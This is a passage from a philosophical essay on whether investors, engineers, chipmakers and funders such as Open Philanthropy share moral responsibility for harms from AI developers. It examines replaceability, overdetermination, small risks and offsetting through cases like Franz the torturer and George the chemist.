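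Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a firmer basis for trust because it was written and public. The company introduced it in 2023 and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

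The explanation may be sincere and even correct, but it shows that the earlier pledge offered little assurance. A developer can easily pause when it has a clear lead. Contributors needed the pledge for when competitors were close behind, but the new policy no longer requires a pause then. People who contributed before February 2026 could reasonably give the pledge some weight, though they should have noticed that the company could rewrite its own policy. Those who contributed afterwards have to judge the developer by its weaker commitment and its conduct.

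### When the developer is justified

If Anthropic's explanation is correct, it may justify contributors' help as well as excuse their trust. Enabling harm is wrong largely because it helps someone else do wrong. If a woman kills a would-be murderer in self-defence, the neighbour who handed her the gun has done nothing wrong, even though he helped to cause a death. A company that makes scalpels doesn't wrong a patient who dies in a risky operation that he needed and agreed to. Similarly, if a developer is justified in exposing the public to a risk, the engineer and the chipmaker normally don't act wrongly by helping, however strict the duty against enabling harm is.

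A developer can have an excuse for releasing a dangerous model even if the release wasn't justified. Suppose the developer mistakenly believes that its model is safe because a testing firm gave it false results. If people die as a result of the release, the developer may not be to blame, but releasing the model was still a mistake that it would have avoided if it had known the truth. A chipmaker that knew the results were false can't use the developer's ignorance as its own excuse, just as someone who hands a loaded gun to a child can't be excused because the child thought it was a toy.

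A justified act can also create a duty to compensate the people it harms. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She acts rightly, but she should still pay for the furniture. Similarly, a developer that is right to release a model may still owe something to those it harms, and investors who profit from the release would find it hard to explain why they should bear none of that debt.

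A developer can argue that it must keep going because its rivals will, but that argument is also less available to some contributors. Nvidia, for example, has put billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to both. A company that supplies competing developers can't justify helping each one by pointing to how fast the others are going, because it is one of the reasons they are going so fast.

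## Ask what would have happened without the contribution

Funders, engineers and chipmakers often defend themselves by saying that if they had refused, the developer would have found someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have made the same contribution. It affects whether refusing would have changed the outcome, but that doesn't mean it affects whether the contributor did harm, enabled it or allowed it. Even if a rival would have sold the developer the same chips and the forty patients at the hospital would have died anyway, the chipmaker may still have enabled their deaths.

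### The torturer and the assassin

Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. This is standard practice in the Gestapo, and if Franz had stayed home sick, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. Franz obviously kills the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability does not make Franz's conduct any less wrong.

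According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she was criticising the theory that people do harm if it wouldn't have happened without them, and otherwise only allow it. The theory gives the right answer about drowning. Someone whose head I push under the water would have lived if I had never existed, whereas someone I fail to rescue from deep water would have drowned anyway. But Kagan found a case in which the theory wrongly counts allowing as doing. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the theory implies that the king killed him. We could avoid this by asking what would have happened if the king had merely been absent, but the case of Franz shows that this version wrongly counts doing as allowing.

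Howard-Snyder's example of two assassins is a problem for Bennett's view that, roughly, people do harm if most of the things they could have done instead would have avoided it. Sassan shoots Victor while Baxter stands ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Baxter would have killed Victor if Sassan had done almost anything else, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely let Victor die. Bennett replied that Baxter would have killed Victor slightly later, so Sassan did bring about a death at that particular moment. But even if Baxter would have fired at exactly the same instant, Sassan still killed Victor.

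Sassan could have saved Victor by shooting Baxter, but Franz probably couldn't have saved anyone by refusing. Franz still kills his victim, so people can do harm even when they couldn't have prevented it. If Franz were excused because Hans was willing to do the same, Hans would be excused on his turn because Franz was willing, and the Gestapo could keep torturing prisoners without anyone in it being responsible.

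### Does a substitute excuse someone who enables harm?

Franz and Sassan do harm themselves, but most contributors to AI developers enable it. Suppose a man and a woman are each willing to lend a car to a drunk neighbour. The woman reaches him first, and he kills a pedestrian with her car. She enabled the death, and the other man didn't. His willingness to lend his car reflects badly on him, but it doesn't mean that she merely allowed the death.

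Removing a barrier needs more care, because something is only a barrier if it would have stopped the harm. A woman who takes away a rock too small to stop a runaway cart hasn't enabled anything. If the rock was big enough, she did remove a barrier, even if a gardener would have taken it had she left it there. So we should ask whether the rock would have stopped the cart if everyone had left it alone. The investor who defeated the safety bill could defend himself by showing that the test the bill required was useless, but not by showing that another investor would have paid for the same campaign.

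The same goes for supplying means. A chipmaker enabled the deaths at the hospital if the developer trained the model on its chips, even if rivals had plenty of similar chips in stock. It didn't enable them if its chips sat unopened in a warehouse.

This creates a problem for Barry's test of whether someone gives rise to cost, which is to imagine that the person had been absent. If the woman who lent her car had been away that evening, the drunk man would have borrowed the other neighbour's car and the pedestrian would still have died. The test therefore implies that she didn't give rise to cost, which is the same mistake that Howard-Snyder's torturer example reveals. Barry and Øverland need a test based on what actually led to the death. They nearly give one when they discuss harms that many people cause together.

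### George the chemist

Williams invented the most famous example of a replaceable worker in 1973. George is a chemist in poor health who can't find a job. He has small children, and the strain of relying on his wife's earnings is hurting the whole family. An older colleague can get him decently paid work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that if George refuses the job, it will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

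A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome for everyone, has to say that George should take the job. His family gains, the weapons are developed more slowly, and nobody loses except the keener chemist. Williams doubted this was right, and certainly didn't think it was obvious. He thought utilitarianism was an attack on people's integrity, because it requires George to set aside convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that efficient.

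Critics replied that the victims of the faster research might resent dying so that George could stay morally pure. Williams later answered that someone can refuse to make weapons because of what weapons do, without thinking about his own purity. That seems true, but refusing for that reason doesn't help the victims either.

Williams's explanation is also of limited use to contributors. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse, but not a chemist who would enjoy the work. A strict duty against enabling harm would apply to both of them. So even if Williams is right, he shows only that George may refuse, not that he must. An engineer with no qualms about a reckless developer can't conclude from Williams's argument that she is free to join it.

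George's case also differs from Franz's because the other chemist would do more damage than George. His colleague's prediction is central to George's justification if he takes the job to protect people by slowing the research down, but it is only a convenient excuse if he takes the job for the salary.

### MacAskill's defence of harmful careers

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, generalized the older colleague's argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that many people could do more good by taking a very well-paid job and giving much of the money away than by working for a charity. One objection is that some well-paid jobs harm people. MacAskill replied that most of this harm would happen anyway, because the employer would hire someone else, but that person would probably keep the money.

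Suppose the engineer gives away the extra $350,000 a year that she earns at the developer. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, her donations save 70 lives a year. If an equally good engineer would have written the same code, she seems to have saved those people without making anyone worse off. A defender of MacAskill could add that the patients at the hospital have no complaint against her, since they would have been no better off if she had not taken the job.

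But the patients do have a complaint. If a thief steals my wallet just before a second thief would have stolen it, I am no worse off than I would have been, but I can still demand my money back from the first. Franz's victim also has a complaint against him, and would still have it if Franz gave his Gestapo salary to an orphanage. MacAskill's argument shows that the engineer's job may do a great deal of good. Someone who accepts a strict duty against enabling harm still has to ask whether that good is large enough to justify breaching the duty.

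The argument also faces an economic objection, because it works best if the developer has a fixed number of vacancies and will fill them all whatever it costs. In an ordinary labour market, pay rises a little when someone withdraws. The higher pay attracts more candidates, but employers also hire fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts 1.5% more engineers and makes developers want 0.5% fewer. If one engineer withdraws, the total number working for developers falls by an average of 0.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.5), or a quarter of an engineer, because other hires make up for only three quarters of her withdrawal.

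Even this may overstate how replaceable she is, because the developer presumably thought she was better than the next candidate. And if she accepts the job, the next candidate may go to work for a rival developer. In that case she has added an engineer to the industry, even though her own employer has no more staff than it would have had without her.

MacAskill later became more cautious. He and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in the great majority of cases they should not take a seriously harmful job.

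### When more people contribute than the harm requires

A developer may have many other contributors who have already paid, as well as substitutes who would have paid. In an example from Barry and Øverland, Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into a lake until the water rises and drowns Robinson, who lives on a small island there. Fewer loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even if Tom had stayed at home. Barry and Øverland call people like Tom overdeterminers. An overdeterminer's conduct makes no apparent difference to whether the harm occurs, but it is of a type that brings about harm because many people engage in it.

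A sceptic says that Tom did nothing wrong, because nothing he did mattered. Barry and Øverland find that hard to accept, since it seems permissible to stop Tom and the others by force to save Robinson. As *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) explains, they describe the death in more detail to show that there is a fact about who contributed to it. Suppose forty loads are enough to flood the island. If the 51 people come one after another, the first forty drown Robinson and the last eleven contribute nothing. If they all shovel at once, each load probably helps to raise the water, and if any one load had been missing, Robinson would have died in a slightly different way.

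When Tom picks up his shovel, though, he may not know which group he will be in. Barry and Øverland therefore say that his reason not to shovel comes from the possibility that he will belong to the set of conditions that actually causes the death. This reason is stronger the more likely that is and the worse the outcome would be. Whether he should refrain, all things considered, also depends on what he knows, what he would lose by refraining, and how much others would gain from what he does.

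We can apply their account to a funding round. Suppose a developer needs $40 million for a dangerous training run and 51 investors give it $1 million each. If the payments arrive in a random order and the developer spends the first $40 million on the run, each investor has a 40/51 chance, about 78%, of having paid for part of it. If the developer pools the money in one account and spends from it, it is more natural to say that every investor paid for part of the run. In both cases, no single investor could have stopped the run by refusing, because the other 50 would still have given enough to fund it.

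Kagan tries to show that refusing might matter. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25. Usually no single customer affects how many chickens die. But if the day's sales come to exactly 25, 50 or 75, any one customer could have prevented an order by staying away. Someone who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell might put the chance of this at 1 in 25. Her purchase then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to die, which averages out to one death per purchase.

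If a developer buys computing power in blocks of $25 million, an investor with $1 million has perhaps a 1 in 25 chance of deciding whether it can afford another block, so on average he pays for $1 million of extra computing power. He therefore can't excuse himself by saying that his share is too small to matter, unless he knows a good deal about how much everyone else is investing.

Barry and Øverland object that Kagan doesn't address customers who know how many chickens the shop will sell. If customers are certain that it will sell 67, each of them can truthfully say that 50 chickens would have died anyway. Barry and Øverland argue that the first 50 customers still have a reason not to buy, because their purchases belong to the set that causes the two orders.

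*Individual contributions to collective harm* replies that their account has a similar gap. The last seventeen customers know that they are outside the set, and if the shop sells only 24 chickens, everyone is outside it. Yet there still seems to be something wrong with buying the meat. The account's reason against buying may also be too weak, since the benefits of the act easily outweigh a small chance of belonging to the set. The most serious objection is that it isn't clear why belonging to the set should be wrong at all. Even if a group acts wrongly, it doesn't follow that each member does. It could matter that Tom makes Robinson die a few minutes earlier. But in another of the paper's examples, a woman who drives her SUV through the desert for fun may only make a great many people imperceptibly thirstier.

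That objection is strongest for small shareholders. Someone who put $1,000 into Anthropic's public offering supplied about one part in 93 million of what investors paid, and it is hard to see how she gives rise to much. The objection is much weaker for Google and Nvidia, which committed $10 billion each. It also doesn't affect an engineer's accountability if, as Kutz would say, she is accountable because she is a member of the team.

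Barry and Øverland treat people like Tom more leniently than other contributors. They think he may shovel waste into the lake if that is the only way to save his own life, but that you may not hand a killer a gun even to save yours. Part of the difference may be that Tom isn't arming anybody, but it also seems to matter that Robinson will drown whatever Tom does.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

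Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows how hard it is to work out what would have happened otherwise. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend.

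Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the grant mainly for this partnership and not for what the money would buy, although it also thought general support was "likely beneficial on its own". It thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and it wanted influence there before that happened. OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger partnership.

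It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to want an independent assessment of the grant, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, to help it decide whether to renew the grant. In the three-year review, it planned to consider whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risks from AI, and whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI to become one. No such review appears to have been published, and the grant page still had none in November 2025. Open Philanthropy also seems not to have renewed the grant, but we can infer little about its verdict from that, because by 2020 OpenAI had created a for-profit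 arm and could raise money from investors. The questions Open Philanthropy announced for its reviews did not include whether its money had sped OpenAI up.

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had been far enough ahead of everyone else to take its time over safety. He said that OpenAI, as a credible competitor, made DeepMind more likely to rush, and that it could help less careful groups catch up by publishing its research. But Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work was relevant to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm by drawing money and attention away from research that was. Several readers replied that he had overlooked Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. One of them, Andrew Schreiber, thought that DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had done far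 more than OpenAI to start a race, because it had humiliated Asia's best players.

In a second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) pointed out that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have given the board seat for something else, which Hoffman thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If the money was important, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he believed increased the danger. One reader replied that pledges aren't cash, and that $30 million could be a much bigger share of what OpenAI had in the bank.

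The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* support that reader. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. If Open Philanthropy paid one $10 million instalment in each of those years, it covered about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. The whole grant came to about 23% of the roughly $130.5 million in contributions that OpenAI actually received from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI reported 99 employees in its 2017 tax return. At its average spending per employee that year, $10 million would have paid for about 35 of them.

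### Did the grant speed OpenAI up?

Dustin Moskovitz, who has provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, later said that he had looked back at messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky about them. He put the probability that OpenAI wouldn't have got started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its other backers might have given more.

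Moskovitz had access to better evidence than most people in the dispute, but he had a stake in the answer, and the messages aren't public. He also answered a narrower question than critics were asking. OpenAI already existed in 2017, so the grant could have sped it up even if OpenAI would have survived without it.

Other evidence about replacement is mixed. OpenAI could find money elsewhere in its early days. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that its assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, now its chief executive. But Elon Musk, one of its founding backers, left the board in February 2018, and by the end of 2019 OpenAI had received only about 13% of the $1 billion pledged to it. According to ProPublica, its net assets were $2.2 million at the end of 2018. If it had spent the same amount without two $10 million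 instalments from Open Philanthropy, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by $17.8 million. Someone else would have had to replace the money quickly, or OpenAI would have had to do less.

Karnofsky, who stayed on the board until 2021, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the matter "highly debatable". He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't existed, a company that cared less about the risks would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not to boost the organisation.

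In July 2023, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) asked members of an effective altruism forum what would have happened without such funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the grant was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, and that any speed-up from the money was tiny. He thought that people from the effective altruism movement and its circles who went to work at OpenAI had caused a much larger speed-up, of six months to three years, but that the grant wasn't responsible for most of them being there. Nick Laing replied that even if the grant had accelerated the race by only 0.001%, it could still have done more harm than good.

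These percentages are less informative than they look. If the race lasts ten years, 0.001% of it is about 53 minutes. Greenblatt thought the true speed-up was probably far larger than 0.001%, though he didn't say how he would measure it. Neither man offered evidence about who would have provided the $30 million instead.

### The grant under full, partial and no replacement

A simple calculation shows how much the grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it. In 2018, OpenAI spent about $4.3 million a month. Without the grant or a replacement, it would have had $30 million less, or about seven months' spending. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of spending brings a dangerous model forward by a month, and that each month of speed-up raises the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. Each month of speed-up then adds ten expected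 deaths.

| Share of the grant that others would have replaced | Extra money OpenAI had because of the grant | Speed-up | Added expected deaths | Money Open Philanthropy supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | 7 months | 70 | $30 million |
| Half | $15 million | 3.5 months | 35 | $30 million |
| All | $0 | None | 0 | $30 million |
| One and a half times | −$15 million | −3.5 months | −35 | $30 million |

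The bottom row covers cases where refusing might have backfired. Moskovitz thinks that without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, OpenAI would probably have turned to investors earlier. It might then have raised more money and moved faster, in which case the grant slowed it down. George's case is similar because the laboratory would get more research out of the other chemist than out of him.

The speed-up column is the least reliable. OpenAI might have dealt with a shortage by dropping its least promising projects, in which case seven months' less spending would have delayed its progress by much less than seven months. But it might also have lost a few researchers whose work was worth more than their salaries. The table also leaves out what other donors did with the money they would otherwise have given OpenAI. If Open Philanthropy's grant freed $30 million that a donor then gave to another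 developer, the grant could still have affected the race, even if that donor would have fully replaced it at OpenAI.

The evidence suggests that someone would probably have replaced at least part of the grant. Somewhere between half and full replacement seems most plausible, but this is a guess, and the bottom row can't be ruled out. Hoffman's point about endorsement needs a separate calculation, because many rich people could have given OpenAI $30 million, but very few could have matched the approval of the largest funder of AI safety research.

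### Which conclusions depend on the numbers

For a consequentialist, almost everything depends on which row is right. The grant could have led to 70 more expected deaths or 35 fewer, before counting whatever good Karnofsky did on the board. The right row matters just as much to anyone whose only reason for refusing to contribute is a duty to aid. Someone who turns down a job to protect strangers does not help them if an identical engineer takes it the next day, and she would do better to spend her effort on something else.

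Open Philanthropy's kind of involvement is the same in every row, because it supplied $30 million in all of them. By the end of 2018 OpenAI had spent nearly everything it had received, so it almost certainly used the money. If OpenAI's work in those years later contributes to a catastrophe for which OpenAI has no justification, Open Philanthropy will have helped to enable it, even if another donor had been ready to give the money instead.

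Replaceability probably affects how much a contributor must sacrifice. Suppose the Gestapo will shoot Franz if he refuses to torture a prisoner. It is much harder to insist that Franz must refuse and die if Hans will torture the prisoner anyway than if refusing would set the prisoner free. So an engineer who would have to give up her life to avoid supplying direct means to a reckless developer may have a good justification for supplying them if she is fully replaceable. But nobody thinks Franz is permitted to torture the prisoner for an extra $350,000 a year just because Hans would do it anyway. Enabling harm is less serious than torture, but a neighbour who rents her car to a drunk driver still can't justify it by saying that the driver would have rented one next door, and an engineer who joins a reckless developer for the money is in much the same position.

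People who contribute to do good can rely more on the argument that they are replaceable, as long as they apply it consistently. An engineer might say that the developer would easily have found someone else to write her code, but that nobody else would have argued for safety in its meetings. Both claims could be true, but they need separate evidence, because the next candidate may well have worried about safety too. Open Philanthropy's position is at least coherent, because OpenAI could have found another $30 million more easily than another director who would visit every week to press for alignment research.

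## Weigh added risk against intended risk reduction

We can trace who contributed to the deaths of forty patients after they have died, but someone deciding today whether to work for a developer or invest in it doesn't know whether anyone will die. She would mostly be making an enormous disaster very slightly more likely. If she hopes to make AI safer, she also has to compare the risk she adds with the risk she expects to remove.

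### One chance in a billion

Suppose a contribution adds a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will kill everyone alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that amounts to about eight expected deaths. But each person's ex ante risk, the probability of harm they face before the outcome is known, rises by only one in a billion. The average American runs that much risk of dying in a road accident about every five minutes, given that nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year.

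Some contributions may add far more than this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the $119.5 billion from Anthropic's share sales raised the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributed equally. A $12,000 share purchase would then have added about one in a billion to that chance, and Google's $10 billion about 1 in 1,200. An added risk of 1 in 1,200 isn't negligible for any individual, and across the world's population it amounts to nearly 7 million expected deaths.

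For anyone who only adds up expected deaths, the $12,000 investment is about as serious as an act that will kill eight people. Contractualists, who think an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, do not add different people's losses together. Some, such as the philosopher Johann Frick, compare what each person stands to gain or lose before the outcome is known.

The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the engineer. Suppose a year in her job adds a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone dying, and that people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each person would then pay one cent to avoid the risk she adds. Summed over everyone, that is $82 million, far more than her extra $350,000. But if we compare her with one person at a time, we weigh $350,000 against one cent. Even if a strict duty made that person's loss count a thousand times as much, it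 would come to only $10, and she could take the job.

However, comparing people one at a time can excuse too much. Suppose a factory's fumes are certain to kill eight people somewhere in the world, and nobody can tell which eight. Each person's risk is again about one in a billion, but hardly anyone would let the owner run the factory for an extra $350,000 a year. Contractualists who consider only each person's risk beforehand need some other reason to stop him.

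Contractualists have a better answer when many people each add a little risk. If ten million people each bought $12,000 of shares, everyone alive would face an extra 1% risk of death, although each investor could say that he had added only a cent's worth of risk per person. A contractualist can reply that the people at risk needn't consider each purchase separately. They can object to a rule that lets anyone make such purchases, because it would expose them to the combined risk.

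### Are some risks too small to count?

A contributor can't use one probability threshold to decide which risks to ignore, because the right threshold depends on how many people could die. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a button that brings a modest benefit but might kill someone. The probability is just below the threshold, so you are about to press it. If you then learn that the button has the same probability of killing a million people, you should think again. A disaster that killed everyone would cause about 8,200 times as many deaths as that.

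Thresholds also work badly when people are already in danger. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, imagines a driver who speeds up as she approaches a pedestrian on a slippery road. She acts wrongly even if the pedestrian's risk was above the threshold before she sped up. AI contributors are usually in her position, because they add to a danger others have already created.

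Kagan suggested a sliding threshold, so that less good is needed to justify an act as the probability of harm falls. Douglas Portmore objected that this still ignores how many people are at risk. Unruh proposes instead that people have a stronger reason not to do something that might harm someone than to do something equally likely to prevent the same harm. The reason against risking harm weakens as the probability falls, though she doesn't say how quickly, and it can strengthen as the number of potential victims grows. On this view, even a one-in-a-billion risk to everyone gives people some reason not to impose it.

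### The paralysis argument

Counting every small chance of doing harm creates a problem for ordinary actions as well as for work on AI. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strict duty against doing harm would forbid almost everything people do. In their example, driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. They estimate that an action that slightly alters 700,000 people's days has probably changed who is born. A single drive may not change who is born, but there is a significant risk that it will. Anyone born as a result will drive, have children and affect other people in turn. Over the centuries, the original drive may cause thousands of fatal accidents and prevent about as many.

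Equally likely deaths and rescues cancel out only if causing a death counts no more than saving a life. Suppose the trip will kill 1,000 people and save 1,000 others, and each death the driver causes counts three times as much as a life she saves. Her trip then comes out 2,000 lives worse than neutral. If she stays at home, other people will die and be saved instead, but she will merely have allowed this, so the two sides balance. Buying milk can't make up the difference. Saving a child's life can't either, because the child's descendants will cause accidents too. She should therefore do as little as possible.

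The argument would fail if people also had a much stronger reason to bring about good than to let it happen, because the lives she saved would then count for more too. MacAskill and Mogensen use another example to reject the idea that people have such a reason. You could use a vial of medicine to save one patient, or let someone else use it to save five. It seems clear that you should let the five be saved.

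MacAskill and Mogensen find it absurd to conclude that people should spend their lives sitting still, so they think something in ordinary beliefs about harm must be wrong unless defenders of those beliefs can avoid that conclusion another way. Defenders might reply that the deaths come about through other people's free decisions. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will use them to murder civilians and can easily buy them elsewhere. They think the trader should refuse, and that the duty against doing harm explains why. Barry and Øverland count arms sellers as enablers, so the example is better evidence that a strict duty can still apply when the harm depends on someone else's decision than that the trader himself does harm.

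James Lenman suggested instead that we disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects in a way that makes moral sense. AI contributors couldn't use this defence anyway, because catastrophe is a foreseeable risk of AI in a way that particular accidents are not a foreseeable result of buying milk. Anthropic warned its own investors about catastrophe.

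MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is that people may act if they do enough to improve the very long-term future, since the expected benefits could then outweigh the harms. This would keep the strict duty but require a much more demanding duty to help others than most people accept.

### Unruh's less demanding answer

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) explores a less demanding solution, in which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when someone's behaviour increases another person's ex ante risk of harm. A drive to the supermarket may kill someone in 200 years, but as far as anyone can tell beforehand, it is just as likely to save that person. The stricter standard therefore doesn't apply, because the drive doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk.

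The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses her condition. Its entry says that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour does *not* increase anyone's risk. That version would apply the stricter standard to the shopper but not to a drunk driver.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar answer in 2019 and rejected it because of an example from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose computer will make it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town is as likely as anyone else to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance could lower everyone's risk of dying. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

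Lowering everyone's risk may not always be enough to justify endangering someone. But ordinary ambulances occasionally kill pedestrians, and towns use them because they save many more people. Kamm's ambulance probably seems worse because its computer will keep driving at a particular person it could avoid. A safety researcher whose work carries some unwanted risk is more like the crew of an ordinary ambulance.

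Unruh's answer doesn't help the investor with $12,000 of shares, because his money only raises everyone's risk. But it might help replaceable contributors too much. Franz doesn't increase his victim's danger by torturing him, since Hans would otherwise do it. So if the stricter standard applied only when someone's total risk went up, it wouldn't apply to Franz.

In her thesis, Unruh describes the duty in a way that does cover Franz. She says that people have a reason not to do things that make *them* more likely to harm a given victim. Franz becomes much more likely to harm the prisoner when he picks up his instruments, whatever Hans would have done. But driving to the supermarket also makes the driver more likely to harm someone eventually, so this version doesn't by itself answer the paralysis argument. A contributor should therefore be wary of using Unruh's 2023 condition to excuse her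 contribution on the grounds that someone else would have made it, even if the condition explains why she may go shopping.

### Adding risk and taking it away

Contributors who mean to make AI safer have a more promising defence, because they may lower people's risk as well as raise it. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue that someone who imposes an excessive risk can sometimes, but not always, make her conduct permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount. The question arises in carbon offsetting, as when a passenger pays someone to plant trees that will absorb the carbon from her flight.

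Two of Unruh's examples show why. Anna's factory releases extra toxic waste into a river, but she also installs equipment that filters out the same amount. Clara has an app that tracks the risks she imposes on other people. When she drives home after drinking, the app compensates by buying more fair-trade products or giving more to charity. Anna seems to have done nothing to the people who live by the river. Clara has endangered pedestrians, and the app's purchases and donations do not make them any safer.

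Unruh concludes that someone who adds risk escapes the duty against doing harm only if they also lower the same people's risk of the same harm, by enough that nobody is in greater danger at any time. The duty applies to Anna if she filters the water along only one bank, because she endangers residents on the other. It also applies if she cleans the air instead of the water, because she has still made residents more likely to be poisoned by the river, even if their overall risk stays the same.

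Unruh is less certain about a case in which someone has poisoned a man's coffee, giving him a 50% chance of heart damage. His wife adds more poison, which raises the chance to 70%, and then adds an antidote that brings it back to 50%. If the antidote neutralises the poison, his wife seems not to have harmed him. If it protects his heart in some unrelated way, she may have harmed him and then compensated him. Unruh leans towards applying the duty in the second case.

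Extinction is unusual because it threatens everyone, so the people a contributor endangers are also the people she protects. The other conditions are harder to meet. Suppose a researcher invents a training method that makes a model slightly more capable and much less likely to disobey its users. If everyone is safer from the moment the developer uses the method, the researcher is like Anna.

Suppose the engineer speeds up training and donates part of her salary to a campaign for safety laws. The laws might make everyone less likely to die, but mostly by restraining other developers. That makes her more like Clara. Unruh, who credits the point to Cullity, distinguishes between reducing the risk from your own actions and stopping someone else from adding to it. But according to Unruh, the philosopher John Broome thinks that emitting carbon and offsetting it is morally on a par with not emitting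 it.

The defence can also fail when the added risk comes before the reduction. Anna filters the water as fast as she pollutes it, but a researcher might help a developer release a more dangerous model this year because she expects her findings to make next year's model safer. Everyone is at greater risk in the meantime, and if the disaster happens this year, her findings will come too late. She also cannot offset a greater risk to hospital patients by making extinction less likely. The patients benefit from the lower risk of extinction too, but they are still more likely to die from a model's dosing error.

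### The safety researcher's sums

A safety researcher thinks that joining a developer will raise the chance of everyone dying by one in a billion, because her work will help the developer build more powerful models, and lower it by two in a billion, because those models will be less likely to escape human control. On balance, she expects to prevent about eight deaths.

She might have the numbers backwards and would then add two units of risk and remove one. If she is 60% confident in her first estimates and 40% in the reverse, she should expect to add 1.4 units (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) and remove 1.6. The table also shows what happens if a strict duty makes the risk she imposes count three times as much as the risk she removes, though the factor of three is invented.

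| Her estimates | Adds | Removes | Expected deaths | If one act does both | If separate acts do each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she believes | 1 | 2 | 8 fewer | Nothing counts against her | 3 − 2 = 1 unit against |
| 60% confident | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 fewer | Nothing counts against her | 4.2 − 1.6 = 2.6 units against |
| Reversed | 2 | 1 | 8 more | 3 units against | 6 − 1 = 5 units against |

For the first two rows, a consequentialist would tell her to join, and needs only the expected deaths column to decide. Someone who accepts a strict duty also has to know whether the same act adds and removes the risk. If it does, nobody is in greater danger in the first two rows, so there is no imposed risk to multiply by three. If she adds risk through one act and removes it through another, she breaches the duty in every row.

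In the separate case, whether she may join depends heavily on how strict the duty is. If she is certain of her first estimates, she may join as long as added risk counts less than twice as much as removed risk. If she is only 60% confident in them, added risk must count less than about 1.14 times as much. So even a mild version of the duty could rule out the job unless her evidence is much better than a hunch.

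Nobody can measure these units, and the people who take such jobs probably don't have typical estimates. Suppose a job adds one unit of risk on balance, and a hundred equally well-informed researchers each estimate its effect. Some will guess too high and some too low. Those who guess that the job reduces risk will apply, so the developer will hire from among the people who made the most favourable mistakes. A researcher whose estimate is much more optimistic than those of equally informed friends should move it towards theirs before she takes the job.

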